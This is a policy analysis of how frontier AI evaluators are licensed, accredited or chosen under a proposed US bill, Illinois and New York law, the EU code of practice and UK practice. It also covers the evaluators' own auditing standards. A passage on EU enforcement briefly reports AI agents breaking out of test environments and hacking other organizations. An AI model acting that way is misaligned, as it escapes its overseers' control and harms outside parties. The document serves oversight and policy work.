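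The Media Rating Council, which vouches only for a service's process, has no comparable rule. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, praised the FRONTIER Act for holding verifiers to the same public standard as developers and for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". An evaluator that expects to be held responsible for its mistakes has more reason to look hard for dangers.

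But a disaster would not prove that the IVO had made a mistake. In the example above, the first model was acceptable even though it had a small chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster happened, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether the IVO had misjudged the risk or had judged it correctly and been unlucky, which would be hard to do calmly a week later.

The threat is also weak when failures are rare. If a careless IVO's approvals created a 2% chance of a visible catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one. The Under Secretary would not have to wait for a catastrophe, because the bill allows extra assessments at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The bill does not require a different IVO to do these assessments, though they would be far more useful if a second team did them.

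An IVO could protect its licence by reporting every fault it could imagine and recommending an expensive fix for each. A developer might then struggle to tell which recommendations were urgent and which the IVO had included to protect itself. Under the rule on obsolete methods, a strict Under Secretary might also revoke the licence of an evaluator whose task set was nearly saturated, as METR's was by March 2026, even if the evaluator was already building harder tasks.

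Revocation would also leave the IVO's clients without the evaluator that the law requires. The bill sets no grace period for finding another, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A single violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, about 7% of annual revenue for a company just over the $5 billion threshold. An Under Secretary might hesitate to cause such disruption. Expert panels could advise on the decision, which might make it easier to defend.

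### One assessment through its deadlines

An IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. Suppose it finishes a report on 1 March and the developer receives it that day.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations |
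| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | The developer files a response with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the original report |
| 1 September | The IVO submits its next report |

The developer and the government receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the government reads it. Anthropic, by contrast, could edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 assessment. The bill also gives an IVO a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records where reasonably necessary. That might have let METR examine the unreleased models for which it had to rely on Anthropic's scores in 2026.

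The public would still see much less than the government. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, and those grounds would probably have justified many of Anthropic's redactions. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full report. Either of them, or a participating state attorney general, could start a review of redactions that seemed too broad, but the bill doesn't give the IVO that power. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the IVO's opinion on the developer's response, so readers could learn of a fault without learning whether the IVO thought the fix was adequate.

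Suppose that on 1 May the IVO learns of a new ability that invalidates its March findings. It must send a supplemental report within seven days, by 8 May. The developer then has until 15 May to reply, the IVO has until 22 May to give its opinion, and the developer must file its response with the Under Secretary by 29 May. The duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the public might not learn until the autumn that the March findings were out of date.

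If the IVO decided on 1 May that the model's failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 May. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, then for 90 days at a time under final orders. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

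The bill gives the government few options between receiving a critical report and using this emergency power. If the IVO concludes on 22 March that the developer's plans are inadequate, section 5 does not require the developer to do anything more. Its penalties apply to a developer that refuses access, misses a filing or fails to hire an IVO, but not to one that rejects the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and might be able to require fixes by regulation, since the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". It is unclear whether that phrase refers to the developer or to the IVO. Fathom's main request was that the bill give the government ways to close such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

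### The developer picks its IVO

The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" a licensed IVO and lets it choose which one. It does not limit how often developers may switch IVOs or require them to explain a dismissal. This invites evaluator shopping, which Congress could prevent only by taking the choice away from developers, for example by having the government assign evaluators.

Section 5, which governs the work of an IVO, also lacks a ban on result-based pay. This is odd, because the bill bans such pay for the yearly compliance audit, which is less important. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of funding, and any sensible version of those rules would forbid a bonus for a favourable finding. But a later Under Secretary could weaken the rules without asking Congress. The omission looks like a drafting slip and would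 be easy to correct.

Supporters reply that IVOs would compete under a common standard and could lose their licences. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable statements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that independent verifiers, unlike fixed rules, can adapt as the technology changes.

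Competition could well produce better methods, but it could also produce more lenient evaluators, because the developers who choose between IVOs are the ones who suffer when an IVO is strict. The bill protects against this better than the first draft of SB 813 did. Developers gain less from a lenient IVO because the government receives every report directly and a favourable report does not shield them from lawsuits.

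### Immunity for evaluators

The FRONTIER Act gives the legal shield to evaluators instead. If a catastrophic risk from a model occurs, nobody can sue a licensed IVO that assessed the model, except over a death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The person suing must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct excludes any IVO that followed the bill's requirements and all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations.

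Even gross carelessness would therefore not be enough for a claim, and property owners would have no claim. If an IVO knowingly ignored evidence that a model could carry out cyberattacks, and the model then destroyed $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO.

There is a good argument for some protection. Liability for a catastrophe of the kind the bill describes could bankrupt any evaluator, especially a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. Insurers might refuse to cover such a loss, or charge so much that only large consulting firms could afford to apply for a licence. Evaluators worried about lawsuits might also avoid the most dangerous models, which most need outside examination.

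Those reasons would justify a cap on damages or protection for honest mistakes, but they hardly justify such broad immunity for a grossly negligent IVO. Because the immunity would block most lawsuits, the main penalty for bad work would be losing the licence. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but its daily fines apply to developers. Holding IVOs accountable would therefore depend almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke a licence. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation.

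Specialist subcontractors might have less protection. For instance, an accounting firm could hold the licence and hire SecureBio to test for biological risks. Under the bill, a subcontractor takes on the IVO's duties, but the immunity clause mentions only a licensed IVO.

### Independent of an industry that pays the bills

California will consider whether an evaluator is independent of the companies it assesses, while the federal bill would require independence from the AI industry as a whole, without defining it. An IVO whose only income came from very large developers would depend on the industry to survive, so the Under Secretary would have to accept less than financial independence or find another source of money. Even METR relies on developers for free access to models.

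Staff independence would also be a problem, since many evaluators have worked for developers and may still own shares in them. The bill requires IVOs to audit the independence of their own staff and leadership, but leaves the Under Secretary to decide how recent a job or how large a shareholding should count against someone. Strict rules could exclude the most capable evaluators, while loose ones would make the required finding of independence meaningless.

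The work may not require very many people. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If five developers each needed that much work on each of four questions, twice a year, the total would be about 1,100 person-weeks, or 23 people working full time. Continuous monitoring and writing new tests would add to this, perhaps a great deal, but the shortage is mainly of rare skills.

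Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would study this market every year. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to entry and assess how independent the IVOs really were. It could also recommend changes to the law. Congress would learn each year whether developers had come to dominate their evaluators, or whether one IVO had become as hard to replace as Nielsen.

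The GAO's required report would not cover whether the IVOs' findings were correct or whether the Under Secretary was licensing the right applicants. The first report is also due within a year of enactment, when there might be no licensed IVOs to study. Still, the GAO's reports would provide an outside review of independence, which the Council's audits have never regularly received.

### From the June draft to the July bill

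The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft already combined requirements for frontier developers with provisions on IVOs. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would also have made CAISI, the government's existing evaluation centre, permanent in law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce to oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems.

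The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. A separate licensing office may be more open to different testing methods, since a body that tests models itself might be tempted to license only evaluators that use its own. But CAISI already has staff who know how to run such tests, and the Under Secretary would have to recruit similar experts while writing the licensing rules in six months.

The sponsors also changed which companies count as large. The June draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill's revenue threshold is lower, so it would cover a company that had spent heavily before it had many customers.

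The biggest argument in June was over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), this would have overridden, for example, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats had rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

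The July bill overrides fewer state laws but drops the three-year limit on the override. It bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The bill does not define "new". States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The training-data law would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophic risk.

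California's SB 813 would probably survive as well, because it places no obligations on developers. The state laws most at risk are those that impose such obligations, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal from the same week as the June draft that would have copied these laws into a federal statute and then preempted the states. A developer can reasonably want one set of rules, but it also gains if the federal version is weaker or takes effect later.

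Delay is a risk under the July bill because preemption has no start date of its own and would apply as soon as the bill became law. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO a year later, very large developers would have another year to hire one, and the first report might take six months more. During those two and a half years, states could not enforce new requirements for outside verification, and no federal IVO would have reported. If no applicant ever qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits, liked the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

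### Reactions and prospects

Many safety advocates thought the July bill was much better than the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, welcomed the changes but said important issues remained. Trahan's office chose these comments, so they don't show how much opposition was left, though the office did include some reservations. Bullock, for example, thought passing such a bill would be "a pretty heavy lift".

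*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer of Virginia led members of both parties in pressing House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

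As of early September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trahan would then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. A new version might therefore depend on whether Trahan could persuade the Democrats who disliked the June draft that the new bill was worth the loss of state powers.

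## Outside evaluation without a licence in Illinois, New York, the EU and the UK

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but other governments have adopted rules on outside evaluation. Illinois will require an audit, New York will require developers to describe how they use evaluators, and the European Union asks developers, through a code, to bring in evaluators. The British government tests frontier models itself. None of the four accredits or licenses private evaluators of frontier models, so developers mostly decide who is qualified.

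| | Must a developer use an outsider? | Who first judges the outsider's qualifications? | Can the government test the model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The developer | The law gives it no such power |
| New York | No, but it must describe any use it makes of them | The developer | The law gives it no such power |
| EU | Yes, if it has signed the code, with two exceptions | The developer, which explains its choice to the regulator | Yes |
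| UK | No | The developer | Yes, if the developer agrees |

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

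The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each of these companies must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

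The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, and issued the required report with each new model. The audit report must describe any material departures from these duties, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough.

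Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate for compliance, but the developer still decides whether anyone outside the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. The developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and an auditor can check whether it kept its promises to use them.

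The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify partly through the experts it has hired. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI. As in the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, the auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

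No official approves the auditor in advance. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the required audit, and could presumably argue that an audit by an incompetent firm does not count. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the Act covers. The Act has no penalty for a careless auditor, whereas California will at least be able to remove one from its registry.

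State officials may also have trouble finding out whether an audit was any good. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the Act describes what they receive as the report "with redactions". A separate clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have some. Illinois should settle whether officials can see unredacted reports before 2028, because without accreditation, reading them is the state's best way to spot a weak auditor.

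### New York's disclosure rule

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million threshold. A large developer's framework must describe in detail how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check its safeguards. With each new model, the developer must also summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

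The Act doesn't require a developer to use any evaluators, and it sets no criteria for who counts as one. A developer could give METR several weeks with a model or hire a general consultant for an afternoon, and either would satisfy the law if the developer described it honestly.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, which gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that two outside evaluators will test every major model for biological risks, while another promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate". The first would break the law by releasing a model after only one evaluator had finished, but the second could comply even if no outsider had tested its model.

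*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, by Schwab, makes this criticism and proposes accreditation as the remedy. The Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Schwab would have that office write criteria for accrediting assessors, with help from bodies that know more about AI, such as the federal standards agency NIST. Developers might still be allowed to choose their own assessors for about 18 months while the office set up the scheme.

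Schwab's assessors would do four jobs: check that a developer follows its framework, repeat its capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. Illinois requires only the first. Schwab concedes that no authoritative standard exists for the fourth, but wants the law to require it and let regulators write minimum criteria afterwards. The office would have to accredit people for a task before anyone had agreed how to do it well. Accrediting assessors for the first three jobs and adding the fourth later would be safer.

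New York's office probably could not impose compulsory accreditation under its present powers, which let it write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. But it might be able to make developers disclose who evaluated their systems, what access the evaluators had, how long they worked and who paid them. This would cost far less than an accreditation scheme and would let outsiders distinguish an evaluation that took several weeks from one that took an afternoon.

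### Who counts as qualified under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", but does not expressly require developers to use outside evaluators. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice, which a developer can sign to show that it complies with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, can try to persuade the regulator that its own testing is enough.

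Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these risks, signatories test their own models and must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them. The risks include large-scale cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
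- have suitable information security
- have agreed to protect confidential business information, if it needs to see any.

The code also gives examples of relevant credentials for people on an evaluation team, such as a doctorate, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used, or three years of work in the field. These show relevant experience, but not that the person can draw out a model's full ability. The code does not require proficiency testing.

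Under the code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free of its control when reaching conclusions. The code doesn't specify how much income from one developer amounts to financial dependence. Free access to models presumably doesn't count as dependence, because the code directs developers to provide it.

The code is more exact about what evaluators should receive. Where appropriate, they should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and enough computing power to repeat tests. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while METR had ten to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1.

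Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access after a model's release, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those METR had for its assessment of Anthropic's research, but a developer may still decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

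Each developer decides for itself whether an evaluator meets the definition of "qualified". It must explain its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time it releases the model. The AI Office can therefore question a poor choice, though often only after the evaluator has finished. The developer must attach the evaluators' own reports as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract could keep an unwelcome report from the AI Office until the Office demanded it.

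The AI Office has also held a workshop on these questions and published the European Commission report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It could use this work to write firmer criteria without setting up a licence.

### When a developer may go without

A signatory can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of that risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that would make the new model more dangerous.

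This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship would rarely qualify, because developers build flagships to be more capable than their predecessors. But the developer runs the comparison itself, using lightweight benchmarks. If it draws out the new model's abilities poorly, it may wrongly conclude that no outside evaluation is needed. The reference model can also be one that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, even if it never went through the code's full assessment.

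A signatory may also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code's example of a suitable search is a public call lasting 20 business days. If the evaluation then takes another 20, the developer has to open the call at least eight weeks before release, not counting the time needed to choose an evaluator and sign a contract.

Evaluators are so few that a developer could try hard and still not find one. It could also fail because it offered low pay or unattractive terms, and the code sets no minimum offer. A developer that finds no evaluator must justify this to the AI Office and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough, but it chooses how much weight to give that uncertainty. An official list of accredited evaluators would make the justification easier to check, because the AI Office could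 ask the listed organizations whether the developer had approached them and on what terms.

### The Commission's power to test a model

The EU can evaluate models without relying entirely on evaluators that developers choose. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, 3% is $600 million, 600 times the maximum first penalty in Illinois.

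Under the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model and, if necessary, to source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

These experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. The code requires an evaluator to be independent only of the developer whose model it tests. An evaluator that depended on OpenAI for its income could therefore test an Anthropic model under the code, but the Commission should not appoint it to do so. Such an appointment is closer to hiring a contractor than to accreditation, because it covers one investigation and gives developers no assurance about the expert's other work.

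The Commission began with formal requests for information, first sent on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said they went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office should therefore be able to compare how developers use evaluators.

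The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Constantin relays a Euronews report that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that might open that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had therefore not yet used its power to test a model or appoint an expert in these two cases.

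The Commission may also face a legal dispute over when its power begins. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have to wait until a developer releases a model in Europe before testing it, even if the company has been using the model internally for months. The code also covers development, but only for companies that have signed it.

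### Notified bodies for high-risk products

The AI Act has an approval system for outside assessors, but it doesn't cover those who assess frontier models. Before they can go on sale, some AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems in medical devices, need a certificate from a notified body, a private or public organization that a member state has assessed and approved. National authorities can rely on their country's accreditor to assess and monitor these bodies, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval.

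A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and have competent staff, procedures for protecting confidential information, and usually liability insurance. The company can generally choose among the bodies approved for its kind of product. It can therefore shop around, as the FRONTIER Act also permits, but only among bodies that somebody other than the company has checked. The Commission can investigate if it doubts that a notified body is still competent.

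It is odd that the assessor of an AI system in a hospital scanner may need official approval when the evaluator of a model that might help someone build a weapon does not. One reason is that notified bodies work best with detailed product standards, and frontier evaluation has few. The contrast also has limits, because the Act lets companies assess many high-risk systems themselves, including most of those used for hiring or lending.

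### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain has no law requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, a broad term for checking and testing AI systems. A year earlier, the government had estimated that 524 firms sold such services in Britain, so the roadmap covers a much larger industry than the few organizations that test frontier models.

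The department considered accrediting assurance firms, certifying their processes, and certifying or registering individual professionals. It chose to start building a profession. Accreditation and process certification both need settled standards to check against, and the department thought AI assurance was not ready for either. It planned to bring together a consortium that would begin with a voluntary code of ethics, then work on skills and the information assessors need from companies. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

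Certifying individual evaluators first helps when methods change quickly, because a skilled evaluator can move to a new test before anyone has written a standard for it. Individual certificates could also help a firm show the competence that Illinois requires. But a person's certificate reveals little about their employer's finances, security or relations with developers. A code of ethics for its staff, for instance, would not end METR's dependence on developers for access. If the code is voluntary, a developer can also hire someone who has never signed it.

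### The UK AI Security Institute as a state evaluator

For frontier models, Britain relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, which does the testing itself. The institute checks whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, while an accreditor would check whether a private evaluator was competent to run that test. The institute's work gives ministers evidence that does not depend on an evaluator the developer hired, but customers can't use it to judge whether to trust a report from Apollo Research or Irregular.

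The institute is publicly funded, so developers do not pay their examiner, but it still depends on them for access. Its agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse, offer less time, or withhold a model until shortly before release. Like METR, the institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose next models it wants to see. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may also want to avoid a quarrel with them.

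The EU, by contrast, has a legal right to test models but too few people who can test them well. In a statement published with the code's safety chapter, the independent experts who led its drafting noted that the British institute had recruited leading researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it had no regulation to enforce. They credited headhunting, faster hiring and pay that was unusually high for government, and urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Evaluators need legal access as well as skilled staff, because they can't examine a model that its developer won't show them.

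The institute has the expertise to accredit private evaluators, but doing so would create a conflict of interest. It would be judging organizations that do the same work and might contradict its findings, and it helps to fund one of them, METR. International rules forbid accreditors to offer the services they accredit, for much the same reason. The institute could instead supply the reference result in a proficiency test, and a separate body such as UKAS could decide which evaluators' results were close enough to it.

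## Standards and oversight run by evaluators and developers

While governments have mostly let developers decide who is qualified, evaluators and developers have started to write their own rules. The most ambitious plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its 48 authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, which former OpenAI employees founded, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

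### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company as a whole. An auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly but miss an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The developer might loosen a filter a week after the audit ends. It might also protect customers' accounts well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, easy to steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and that each report state on a four-level scale how much confidence readers can have in it.

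| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across the company | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
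| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat |

The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. It predicted that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that the top two levels might do so in 2027 with heavy investment in the technology. Level 4 is for cases, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, in which a very suspicious party has to believe the result.

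METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic looks like level 2 on this scale, judging by its length, staff interviews and internal data. But a level 2 auditor is supposed to reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, and METR could not do that for the unreleased models, so on that point the assessment was closer to level 1. It might be better to grade access, time and reliance on the company separately, because a single number doesn't show such differences.

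The paper also describes shortcomings in evaluation practice as of December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than any customer. They usually tested a model at a single point in time and seldom examined the company's safety culture or decisions. They worked under confidential contracts, and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. The paper recommends standard contracts and continuous monitoring, with findings withdrawn as soon as their assumptions stop being true. METR later gained access to Anthropic's offices and internal tools, which addressed some of these shortcomings for one evaluator at one company.

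To protect independence, the paper would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Recent employees of developers could still do narrow technical work under someone else's lead, which is a reasonable exception when so few people have the skills. The paper also says that an audit firm should not depend heavily on one client, and notes that other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An evaluator whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. The paper accepts that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

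The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. If the company wrote the summary, the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. METR had no arbitrator to appeal to when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence.

### An auditor of auditors

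To make sure that auditors follow these rules, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. A government would have the final say over the standards.

Congress created the PCAOB because accountants had failed to police themselves. Until 2002 the large accounting firms reviewed each other's quality controls. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit. Around the time of the bankruptcy, Deloitte, a rival firm, reviewed Andersen's quality controls and approved them. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company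 that Andersen also audited, admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. The next month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which established the PCAOB.

The Act gave the PCAOB an income that the firms it inspects can't cut off. Public companies pay most of it through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and brokers pay a smaller share. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, approves the budget and appoints the five board members, only two of whom may be accountants. The Media Rating Council, by contrast, depends on dues from companies that vote on the ratings they use to buy and sell advertising.

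PCAOB inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, and read the working papers of selected audits. In 2023 they found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. It is still a poor result after twenty years of oversight, but the public knows about it because the inspection reports are published. However, criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

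The PCAOB's own staff have also compromised it. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the inspectors planned to examine. Other PCAOB employees leaked later plans, and one of them was looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG partners used the lists to review the chosen audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams.

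An accreditor of AI evaluators would be open to the same trick. Suppose an evaluator completes twenty evaluations a year, ten of them with serious faults, and an accreditor checks three at random. The accreditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one faulty evaluation. If the evaluator knows in advance which three will be checked, it can fix only those, and the accreditor will find nothing. Accreditors and evaluators would also recruit from the same few hundred people, so someone on the accreditor's staff would often be considering a job with an evaluator.

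*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the overseer could ask a second auditor, with the same access, to repeat an audit. This is harder to game than an inspection of files because the second team produces its own evidence. It is also slow and expensive, and the developer would have to provide access twice. To guard against capture, the paper proposes that many board members come from outside both AI and auditing, that funding come from several sources, and that several governments have a say in who sits on the board.

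All this would take legislation. In the meantime, the paper suggests that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund watchdogs to grade audits and auditors. That could start quickly, but AI companies would be helping to pay for the grading of their own auditors.

### AEF-1

Evaluators have already written a standard for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the group.

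Under AEF-1, the developer may not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator's pay may not depend on the result. Evaluators should choose their own methods. They must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation. The standard also covers disclosure of limits on an evaluator's access and on what it may publish. Readers can then see, for example, that an evaluator had ten days with a model and could not publish certain results, but disclosure does not ensure that ten days was long enough.

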